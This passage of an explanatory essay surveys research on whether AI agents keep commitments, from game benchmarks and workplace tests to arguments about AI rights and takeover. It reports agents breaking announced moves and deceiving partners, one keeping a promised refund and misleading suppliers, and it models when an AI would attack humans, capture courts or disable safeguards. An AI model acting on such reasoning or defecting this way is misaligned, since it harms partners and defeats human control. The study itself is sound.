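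In the example, the agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. It then asks for a rating, and the hotel gets only 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock blocks both actions because neither has a valid proof, so it doesn't need to recognise greed or trickery.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold from start to finish, whatever the agent tries. The theorem assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the models of the tools include everything that could happen, that the Airlock's own procedures for starting and maintaining the contract respect its terms, and that the Airlock runs as specified.

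That guarantee covers only the contract's records. It protects the family's actual money and passport only if the records match the world and the written terms are enough to secure what the family wants. A contract could, for example, require a flight and a hotel but not require that their dates match. The agent must also have no way to act except through the Airlock. If that condition holds, the same justification works for every agent, including a malicious one.

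Under these assumptions, even a €1 million bribe would not enable the agent to book the unrated hotel. But a more capable agent might find a flaw in the Airlock or a way around it, so the guarantee depends on how well people build the Airlock rather than on what the agent stands to lose.

The framework is also better at preventing forbidden actions than at making an agent do what it promised. If the travel agent does nothing, it breaks none of the terms. The contract expires after 30 days, the family gets its €300 back, and the agency loses a fee. To guarantee that our scrap dealer gets paid every month, the Airlock would have to hold up to $2.4 million of the foundry's money, the price of the whole year's metal.

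Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents could find proofs quickly enough in practice and whether people could write contracts that match their intentions. They also warn that two parties could use unbreakable commitments to harm a third.

### An AI that cannot defect

The travel contract restrains both sides, since the family can't withhold the €300 once the agent has proved the job is done. An AI that restrains only its own user leaves that user open to exploitation. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when people can choose such an AI.

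People in the model meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, each through an AI. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Everyone can see which kind of AI the other person has chosen. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the other person to. Nobody can see which type another person is.

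In Ao and Wu's example, two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 6.

Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they would need at least a 50% chance of meeting someone who cooperates, so they all defect and everyone gets a payoff of 1. A moral AI solves this problem because other conditional cooperators can see that its user will cooperate and are willing to do the same.

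However, not all conditional cooperators adopt a moral AI. The choice makes a difference only against people with unconstrained AI. When 70% of conditional cooperators have a moral AI, the other 30% make up 12% of the population. Having a moral AI raises a person's payoff by 5 when they meet one of this 12%, because both cooperate instead of defecting. It lowers their payoff by 1 when they meet a selfish person, which happens 60% of the time. The expected gain and loss are both 0.6, so nobody has a reason to switch.

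Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit everyone who has given up the ability to defect. Ao and Wu assume that the type of person with higher material payoffs gradually becomes more common, and they don't count the satisfaction from cooperating as a material payoff.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
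|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As conditional cooperators become rarer, a moral AI is more likely to meet someone selfish, so demand for it falls. Once conditional cooperators are down to a sixth of the population, nobody wants moral AI and everyone defects again. Without it, the two types would have earned the same and conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

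This result comes from a model and may not apply to most business. People in the model never meet again and have no reputations, whereas the foundry and its dealer trade every month. Preferences may also change much more slowly than AI products do.

Small imperfections change the outcome only slightly. If people can see each other's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful, and its users disappear when conditional cooperators fall to about 21% of the population. If a moral AI fails to restrain its user 10% of the time, it becomes a little more attractive, because others still trust it and its user can sometimes defect. It then keeps some users until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5%.

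Letting people refuse to deal with each other can make a much larger difference. In one equilibrium, everybody chooses a moral AI and turns away anyone without one. Selfish people go along with this because they would otherwise have no one to trade with, and both types earn 3. In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium a society would reach.

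People also have to recognise unconstrained AI before they can refuse it. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a technical standard under which an agent presents a card listing its provider, version and abilities. The card does not yet certify what the agent is unable to do.

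## Do today's AI agents keep their word?

Until people can check what an AI agent is unable to do, they have to judge it by how similar agents behave. In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI agents keep their word. Some had language models announce a move in a simple game and then choose freely, while others gave agents small promises to keep in a simulated workplace.

### One round and no penalty

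In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on six games. In one, three fishermen share a lake and may each catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The researchers told a model the catches it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual catch. The model faced no penalty for changing its mind, and there was no second round.

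On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The average hardly changed when groups grew from three players to five.

Many of these breaches hurt nobody. Suppose a model has announced a catch of two fish and two other fishermen have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish and the lake collapses. The model can save the lake by breaking its promise and catching only one. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted breaches by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming that the other players kept their word.

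| Type of breach | Model's own payoff | Group's result | How often models took the chance when they had one | Share of all scenarios, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% | 29% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% | 16% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% | 3% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% | 9% |

(The last column averages the paper's per-model rates.) Selfish breaches, which a partner has most reason to worry about, made up a little over a quarter of the total.

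Some models seem to have ignored their own announcements. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. A player always earns most by contributing nothing. A player that did so every time would keep its word only after announcing zero, one of six possible announcements, so it would break its word in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all broke their word in 83% of cases.

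Qwen3-30B never broke its word in that game, but it had the highest rate of missed win-win breaches across the six games, about 27% compared with about 2% for GPT-5. It may have kept some promises because it failed to identify the gain from breaking them, in which case a more capable model that was equally willing to break promises would break more.

A self-interested player would also have broken its word whenever that raised its payout, because no enforcer could punish it, it had no future dealings to protect, and it had invested nothing. The researchers even prompted the models to maximise their payout. They also chose the announcements, so the 56.6% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would break its own promise to someone who was relying on it.

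Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the explanations that accompanied 20,428 breaches. About half of the explanations (10,132) never mentioned the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. The paper concludes that most of the nine models break promises without saying so. Its figures support this for only four of them, even counting explanations that mention the announcement without acknowledging any change. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so leaving out the announcement is weak evidence that a model overlooked it.

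### Ten rounds with the same partners

The follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models write their own announcements and kept them in the same group of five for ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Each player privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce.
2. The players made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
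3. Each player saw all the announcements and privately chose its move.

Everyone then saw the results and rated the other players' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings went into the next round's prompt. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 runs of each, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds (one player's part in one round). Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which two later studies tested.

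The table shows how often players broke their announcements in groups made up of five copies of one model.

| Game | Source of temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone splits the bill, so an expensive dish costs the others money | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
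| Tragedy of the Commons | The fishing game | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must give up a reward or the whole group loses | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | The token game | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 of its agent-rounds of Weakest Link but broke it in most of its rounds of the Volunteer's Dilemma, so no single rate describes how honest it is. Its perfect record in Weakest Link is also limited evidence of honesty, because a player who expects the others to make the greatest effort earns most by doing the same. The players therefore had good reason to keep a promise to make that effort, even with no later rounds at stake.

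Agents can break their promises often without exploiting one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is worth $10 to a diner and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. With five diners splitting the bill, ordering the expensive dish brings a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share. But if everyone orders it, each diner nets $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Llama's diners therefore broke their word almost every time but still earned $2.99 each.

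Promise-breaking often fell as a game was repeated. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all the Claude players broke their word, and in the second only 6% did. But their average payoff stayed at $2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish and had mostly stopped promising not to. Similarly, GPT-5.2's rate of promise-breaking in the public goods game fell from 97% to 5%. By the last round its players were earning 5.03 tokens each, compared with 5 if they had all contributed nothing and 7.5 if they had all contributed everything.

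Claude's players became more cooperative in the public goods game. Their rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 8%, and their average payoff rose from 5 tokens to 6.07, which implies they contributed about two of their five tokens on average. In the fishing game, the rate of broken announcements fell from 95% to 41%, and the average catch rose from zero to 1.34 fish.

The researchers identified one case in which promise-breaking rose. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its word in 10% of choices in the first round and 38% by the sixth, perhaps because it had learned that another player would volunteer. Llama's rate in the same game started at 98%, fell to 41% in the second round, and then climbed to 70% in the last.

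In the Diner's Dilemma, fairly patient players had enough to gain from later rounds to keep a promise to order the cheap dish. A diner who cheats while the other four keep the promise gets $6.80 instead of $3, a gain of $3.80. If everyone then orders the expensive dish in every later round, the cheat earns $1 less per round than if everyone had kept the promise. By the condition for self-enforcing agreements, players would keep the promise if their discount factor was at least 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. GPT-5.2 and Claude nonetheless broke it in the first round in nearly every case, before anyone had given them a reason for distrust. They may have placed little value on later rounds or expected the others to cheat. The prompts did not specify the number of rounds.

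Where models broke promises most often, their private plans had usually described the breach beforehand. This was true of more than 90% of GPT-5.2's and Llama's breaches in the Diner's Dilemma. This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that explanations often left out the promise, but the two prompts were very different. The later study's prompt asked separately what the model would do and what it would announce, which might itself suggest that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the choice.

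### When the partners run on different models

Mixed groups had a new problem of unequal earnings, because the models responded differently to other players' announcements. When a single Llama player joined four Claude players in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, it earned $0.02 a round and they earned $2.62. With four GPT-5.2 players, it earned $0.82 and they earned $2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, while the others ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced.

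All five diners pay the same share, so anyone who orders the expensive dish ends up $5 ahead of anyone who orders the cheap one. The $2.60 gap in the Claude group therefore means Llama ordered the cheap dish about 52 percentage points more often than its companions. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements.

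A single Claude player among GPT-5.2 players lost nothing, because both models ordered the expensive dish. Llama didn't lose in every mixture either, since two Llama players grouped with three GPT-5.2 players came out $2.85 ahead. In most of the other games, the gaps between Llama and its partners were much smaller. A firm that wants to know how its agent will fare with another company's agent would have to test that pair on the kind of deal they will make.

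### Reputation systems and contracts between agents

In the games so far, players could do little to hold one another to an announcement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested players: repeated play, reputation systems, contracts, and mediators that can make decisions on the players' behalf. It uses four social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma.

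Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in a single round without mechanisms to support cooperation, whether or not they reasoned first. The mechanisms could improve cooperation, but Shi and colleagues' account of these results notes that cooperation from repeated play weakened when players kept changing partners. A foundry's AI buyer may deal with dozens of scrap dealers, so each dealer needs to know how the buyer has treated the others.

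*CoopEval* also cites recent evidence that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in such games. If this continues, agents' good behaviour may depend more on penalties and records as the agents improve. However, the evidence comes from games with artificial payoffs, and developers can train models to behave differently.

Studies of people may not be a good guide to how these models will behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with published results for human players. In prisoner's dilemma studies, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of choices, but every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. Human cooperation also tends to decline when the same players repeat the dilemma, but only three of the models showed this decline.

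*CoopEval* tested reputation inside a game. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a system in which working agents could carry their reputation from one partner to the next. Each confirmed success or failure would change an agent's score, and an agent trusted by other trusted agents would gain some of their standing. Agents could also stake money or reputation on their claims. If the provider replaced the underlying model, the old evidence would expire and the agent would have to prove itself again.

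That last rule would stop a new model from inheriting a record it hadn't earned, but it creates a version of the known last round. The earlier agent would cheat unless it stood to lose at least 15 periods of trust. If its record will expire when the next version arrives, it has no reason to stay honest once the update is less than 15 periods away. Partners who knew the release date would have to become wary even earlier. Attaching the record to the company running the agent would avoid this problem, as long as the company was answerable for every version.

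### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

An agent can also break its word without gaining anything. A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it might promise to remind that person about the rent tomorrow morning. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an "empty commitment", a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out.

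Such a promise can be empty because the agent lacks a tool it needs, such as email, or won't be running when the time comes. The agent may also promise that a colleague will call when it can't give anyone that task. The researchers also counted related cases in which an agent promised a reminder but didn't use its reminder tool, or said it had set a reminder when it hadn't.

The researchers put 293 requests to models in five set-ups, one with no tools and the others with various combinations of basic tools, a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to people. With no tools and no description of their limits, four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, mostly because it declined the request or asked a question instead of promising. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the responses, so this comparison needs some caution. The rates don't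 show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates and found almost no suitable ones in public chat records.

Telling the small models when they would run and what they could remember cut failures nearly in half on tasks they had no way to do. It made no difference when they had a scheduler but failed to use it. Instructing them to call the right tool or decline removed most failures, but also made them refuse many things they could have done. A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones worked better, with fewer needless refusals.

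An empty promise isn't a defection, because the agent doesn't break it for gain. A larger penalty on the agent for backing out wouldn't help, since no penalty can make a program run when it is switched off. Penalizing the company that deployed the agent might help, because the company can add a scheduler or pay for the checking program.

### Who can let an agent off its promise?

An agent with the right tools also has to know who may release it from a promise. Suppose an office assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and another colleague then tells it not to bother. Ordinarily, only Alice or someone she has authorised can cancel the promise, even if the colleague outranks her. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 1,440 scripted workplace conversations of this kind and reported results for 1,080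 of them.

The smaller open models often carried out promises they had been released from. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs where the person it had made the promise to directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then, a few turns later, acted as if it had never happened.

Two larger models had the opposite fault of dropping a promise when a colleague with no authority directly told them to. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since the two models dropped 17% and 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two-thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

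These figures come from agents with no instructions about who could cancel. A one-paragraph policy raised GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81%, but it did not stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. Those models did better when they kept and updated a written list of their commitments. Another model, gpt-6-luna, was fully correct in 49% of cases with the policy alone and in 83% with the policy and a list.

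An agent that drops a promise whenever a colleague tells it to is of limited use to outsiders. The foundry's scrap dealer could have a year's contract and still lose his July order because someone in the wrong department messaged the AI buyer. He would still be entitled to damages from the foundry, but the agent would have done very little to protect the contract.

### Sticking with a failing project

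If AI agents commit the sunk-cost fallacy as people do, they may stay with a partner even when a better offer outweighs the cost of leaving. The evidence that they do is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found much less of this tendency to stick with a failing choice when a model decided alone. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test from research on human managers. The model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people were most likely to put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.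 When o4-mini's own choice had done badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice.

The result changed when two copies of the model made the decision together. They escalated their commitment to the failing division in 99.2% of runs when they were equals, and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. It isn't clear why equals did so much worse. If the finding holds for other models, a company that has several agents check each other's investments might find it harder to abandon a bad one.

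In a final test, the prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation, but the prompt also tied the executive's stock options, job and reputation to the division. The executive could still lose all three, just as Becker's engineer could lose a pension, so favouring the division may have been sensible for the executive but bad for the company.

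All of these results come from one model released in 2025. The main test also closely follows a famous experiment that may have appeared in the model's training data, so the model may have learned to answer it correctly.

### Agents that run a business

An agent that runs a business for months has more chance to build up ties than one that plays ten rounds of a game. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment with the testing company Andon Labs in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting a staff discount, the model announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It gained nothing by going back on its word, so this looks more like poor memory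 or an eagerness to please than defection.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of about $8,000, well ahead of earlier models. The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money, reasoning that every dollar counted. It also misled suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and there were signs that it knew it was in a simulation.

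The refund is a clearer case of defection than the discount codes, because the model considered paying and chose to keep the money. But the customer, who was owed $3.50, had almost no way to punish it. As with the announcements in Shi and colleagues' games, very little held the model to its promise, and it lost nothing of its own when the simulation ended. Such tests are evidence of how a model behaves when breaking its word has few consequences for it. An agent might behave much better if it had valuable assets and needed its partners, or worse if it had enough power to ignore them.

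None of these experiments varied only how much an agent needed its partners. Researchers could do this by letting an agent trade with the same suppliers for several hundred rounds and then giving it the means to make the goods itself. Like the earlier agent that learned to supply itself, it might then be better off breaking its word. If it kept its promises anyway, it might be honest for reasons other than self-interest, or it might have guessed that it was being tested.

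## Could an AI shed its commitments once it was strong enough?

An AI agent that learned to make what its suppliers sold would have less reason to keep its promises to them. It could break those promises openly or get out of them in other ways, which call for different abilities.

| Route out | How it frees the agent | What the agent needs | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | It stops performing and accepts the losses | A gain larger than the exit cost | An enforcer that can reach its assets |
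| Buy-out | It pays its partner to release it | Money | A partner who won't sell, as the Sioux would not sell the Black Hills |
| Renegotiation | It gets easier terms | Alternatives good enough that its partner prefers worse terms to none | A partner with equally good alternatives |
| New identity | It returns under a name with no record | Fresh accounts, or copies that nobody can trace to it | Entry fees, waiting periods and registration |
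| Capture of the enforcer | It controls whoever would impose the penalty | Political influence, force or skill at hacking | An enforcer beyond its reach |
| Replacing the partners | It gets what they supplied from somewhere else | Other suppliers, or the skill to do the work itself | A resource that only the partners have |

An AI could gain influence over the courts and learn to do without its partners without breaking a promise, so anyone watching only for broken promises would miss the change. Suppose an AI runs a business like the foundry, whose exit cost was $7.5 million. If it can make sure the court rules in its favor, it no longer faces the $3 million of expected damages. If it also stops needing its customers, losing the $2.5 million of future dealings no longer matters. Its exit cost falls to $2 million, so it would now gain by taking the offer worth $7 million that it used to turn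 down.

### Trade or attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that a capable AI could have good reason to honour its contracts even if it cared nothing for human welfare. They want the law to let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

By default, an AI belongs to the company that built it, which can delete or retrain it at will. If the AI has goals that the company doesn't share, the company has a reason to delete or retrain it, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein assign illustrative values to these choices.

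| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects deletion and has nothing else to lose.

Humans could promise not to delete the AI and to treat it somewhat better while it worked for them. Salib and Goldstein model this as giving the AI part of the 5,000 that humans would get by dominating it. If humans hand over 1,500, they keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, and the AI gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But if dominating the AI is worth only 3,999, handing over even 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999, so no transfer leaves both sides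 better off. Humans also give something up for as long as they keep the promise, which gives the AI a reason to expect them to break it.

A sale, by contrast, benefits both parties. The AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Once a court can award damages for breach, each side in the model gets 3 from a trade that both honour and only 2 if either cheats. They can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack happens once and ends all trade. A successful attack is worth 5,000, so Salib and Goldstein calculate that trade is worth more after 1,667 rounds, when each side has gained 5,001.

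### How patient the AI would have to be

That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only if the AI is extremely patient. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade, counting the present round, is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6,000, and the running total passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

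How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade.

| One round of trade every | Lowest discount factor per year | Highest yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.9994 | 0.06% |
| Month | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| Week | 0.969 | 3.2% |
| Day | 0.803 | 24% |

An AI that traded every day could be less patient than most companies and still prefer trade to seizure, if each day's trade were worth about 1/1,700 of everything it could seize. Salib and Goldstein chose their numbers only to illustrate the argument, and nobody knows the real ratio.

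The 1,667 rounds also have to be in the future. An AI that has already traded 1,667 times has earned its 5,001, and if it could keep that, attacking would bring it another 5,000. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by setting an attacker's total at 5,000 however long it has been trading, as if the attack wiped out its earlier earnings. That may be partly right, since an AI that destroyed the banks would lose its bank balance, but it would still have the results of any calculations it had run on computing power it bought.

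In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein work through a smaller version of the game with three rounds, in which each honoured trade is worth 4 and a successful attack 10. Trading three times brings in 12, so the AI does better to trade than to attack at the start. But if it trades twice and can keep the 8 it has gained, attacking in the third round brings its total to 18. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their main result needs a game with no known last round. Even in such a game, an AI deciding whether to attack has no reason to count the trades it has already made.

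Trade can also make an attack more rewarding. If humans save the 3 they earn in every round and an attacker could take all of it, the prize grows from 5,000 to 8,000 after 1,000 rounds. For trade to remain the better choice, the AI's discount factor would then have to be above 0.9996, unless each trade had become more valuable too.

Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to trade too. If humans attack while the AI is still trading, the AI gets nothing, but it could have had 1,000 by fighting. If endless trade is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only if it sees at least a 50% chance that humans will too. If trade is worth 30,000, a 4% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights early, while humans could still gain by dominating them. Giving up that gain would be good evidence that humans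 meant to trade.

### Why one peace treaty isn't enough

Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts between humans and AIs, rather than one contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other. They reject the single contract because no court could enforce it. If the AI broke it and won, there would be no working court left, and perhaps nobody left to bring a case. If humans broke it, they would have destroyed the only party with a claim. A court can deal with a smaller breach, such as an unpaid bill for a vaccine.

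But those small contracts depend on the same courts. A judge can order an AI to pay for computing power, but can't stop it from overthrowing the legal system. In the model, contracts make each trade safe enough to be worth doing, and the AI doesn't attack the legal system because it wants to go on trading. If the AI no longer wanted anything that humans could sell, the contracts would still be legally valid but would give people very little protection.

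### How much power is too much?

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power". Humans can reliably control a low-power AI whatever it wants, and they give GPT-4 as an example. A high-power AI could defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk, so rights would make no difference to it, since it would win with or without them. Moderate-power AIs are the wide range of roughly human-level systems in between, which might win a conflict but could also lose a great deal.

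We can extend their model to include the risk that an attack fails. If an attack succeeds with probability p and brings the AI nothing if it fails, its expected value is 5,000p. An AI with a discount factor of 0.999 values endless trade at 3,000, so it attacks once p exceeds 60%. It might trade honestly for years while its chance of winning was 50%, then attack when that chance reached 70%, even though humans had treated it well throughout.

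Salib and Goldstein think an AI would need to be extremely powerful before it had nothing to gain from peace, because wars destroy resources and end profitable trade. Their model supports this only if the AI is very patient, since a less patient one would attack well before it was sure of winning.

Trade might also help an AI become this powerful, since the AI could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to invest in weapons or influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. AIs would also have to keep records of how they used computing power and show them to regulators. Because a violation might not yet have hurt anyone, the penalty would depend on how much closer it had brought the AI to being ungovernable. These rules would make it harder for an AI to outgrow its enforcers only if regulators could detect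 violations while still strong enough to punish them.

Another proposal is to make victory less valuable. An automatic system could cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which would probably hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. If this halved the value of winning to 2,500, an AI that valued trade at 3,000 would not attack even if it were certain to win. But it would have a strong reason to look for a way to disable the system first.

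### Would a much stronger AI still want to trade?

The model works over the long run only if humans keep offering something worth 3 a round. An AI might want their land, power stations or computers, but once it had bought those, it would have no reason to keep trading unless it also wanted human labour.

An AI that was better than people at every task might still hire them, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

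An AI could copy itself and so might never run short of time, but it would still need chips and energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and has a server that needs repair. The AI could guide a robot through the work using 10 hours of a specialised chip's time and 20 kilowatt-hours of energy. A person would use none of the chip's time but would need 100 kilowatt-hours in food, heating and transport. The better option depends on whether the AI is shorter of chip time or energy.

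| | Chips are scarce | Energy is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the AI of an hour of chip time | $10 | $0.10 |
| Value to the AI of a kilowatt-hour | $0.10 | $5 |
| Cost of repairing the server itself | $102 | $101 |
| Cost of the energy a person needs | $10 | $500 |

When chips are scarce, the AI could pay the person $50 for the repair and both would be better off. But if energy were scarce instead, the AI would rather do the repair itself, and it would also want the energy that people use to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in this case, since the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply "and let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more capable AI might end the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again.

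Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade under the right conditions, but the gain can be tiny. If human work is worth only 0.01 a round to the AI, endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the AI's discount factor is above 0.999998. The AI might also get the work without paying for it. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack would kill the workers, but an AI that could subdue people without killing them might force them to maintain its servers. Comparative advantage would give it a reason to keep them alive but not to respect their property.

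Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between groups of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could still suffer if they turned to violence, so the results are weaker evidence about an AI that could attack without fear of retaliation.

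### Why a superintelligence might break its word

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people should not rely on an AI's promises about what it will do once it is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. Its developers offer to let it grow if it promises to devote a large share of the universe's resources to a wonderful future for people. The AI has every reason to accept, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that once it became a superintelligence, it would have no reason to keep the promise.

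An AI may not value promises for their own sake. People evolved in groups where a reputation for keeping promises was useful, but the benefits often came much later. Evolution could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than an ability to work out when cheating would benefit them. That is why people sometimes keep promises that leave them worse off. Developers train AIs by a very different process, which could produce an AI that keeps its word only when doing so is useful.

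Developers could also train an AI directly to keep promises. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever it learned might develop into something strange as the AI became more capable, much as human appetites led people to invent ice cream. They accept that a weaker AI may keep its deals, and may even sincerely make a promise that its more capable successor ignores, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. These claims are predictions from how training works, because nobody has yet watched a promise-keeping AI grow into a superintelligence.

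Without a sense of honour, an AI would need a practical reason to keep its word. A superintelligence that controlled the world would have none, because it would face no penalty for breaking its promises and would need nothing more from the people it had dealt with. If it had promised humans even 1% of its resources, it would be better off keeping that 1%.

A young AI might wish it could make a binding promise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one whose developers know that a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy humanity and the AI. The developers and the AI would both gain enormously from a deal, but the developers can't tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that is lying or mistaken about its own future choices.

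Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting an AI's promise to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000. You should buy only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works. If the dealer sees that you can't tell the difference, he will bring out a broken one. Similarly, if humans would release any AI that made the right promise, an AI would gain nothing by being the kind that keeps it. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, another page of the supplement, concludes that humans can't use their power over a weak AI to limit what it does as a superintelligence.

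The AI could offer tools for checking its honesty or help build safeguards. But its developers would have to judge whether the tools worked, and an AI clever enough to design strong safeguards might also be able to hide a way around them.

### Agents that can read each other

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a promise can affect what an agent does later, even without punishment, if the other party can examine the agent's mind and predict its choices. In 2014, researchers at their institute showed how this could work, using simple programs that can read each other's code and play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

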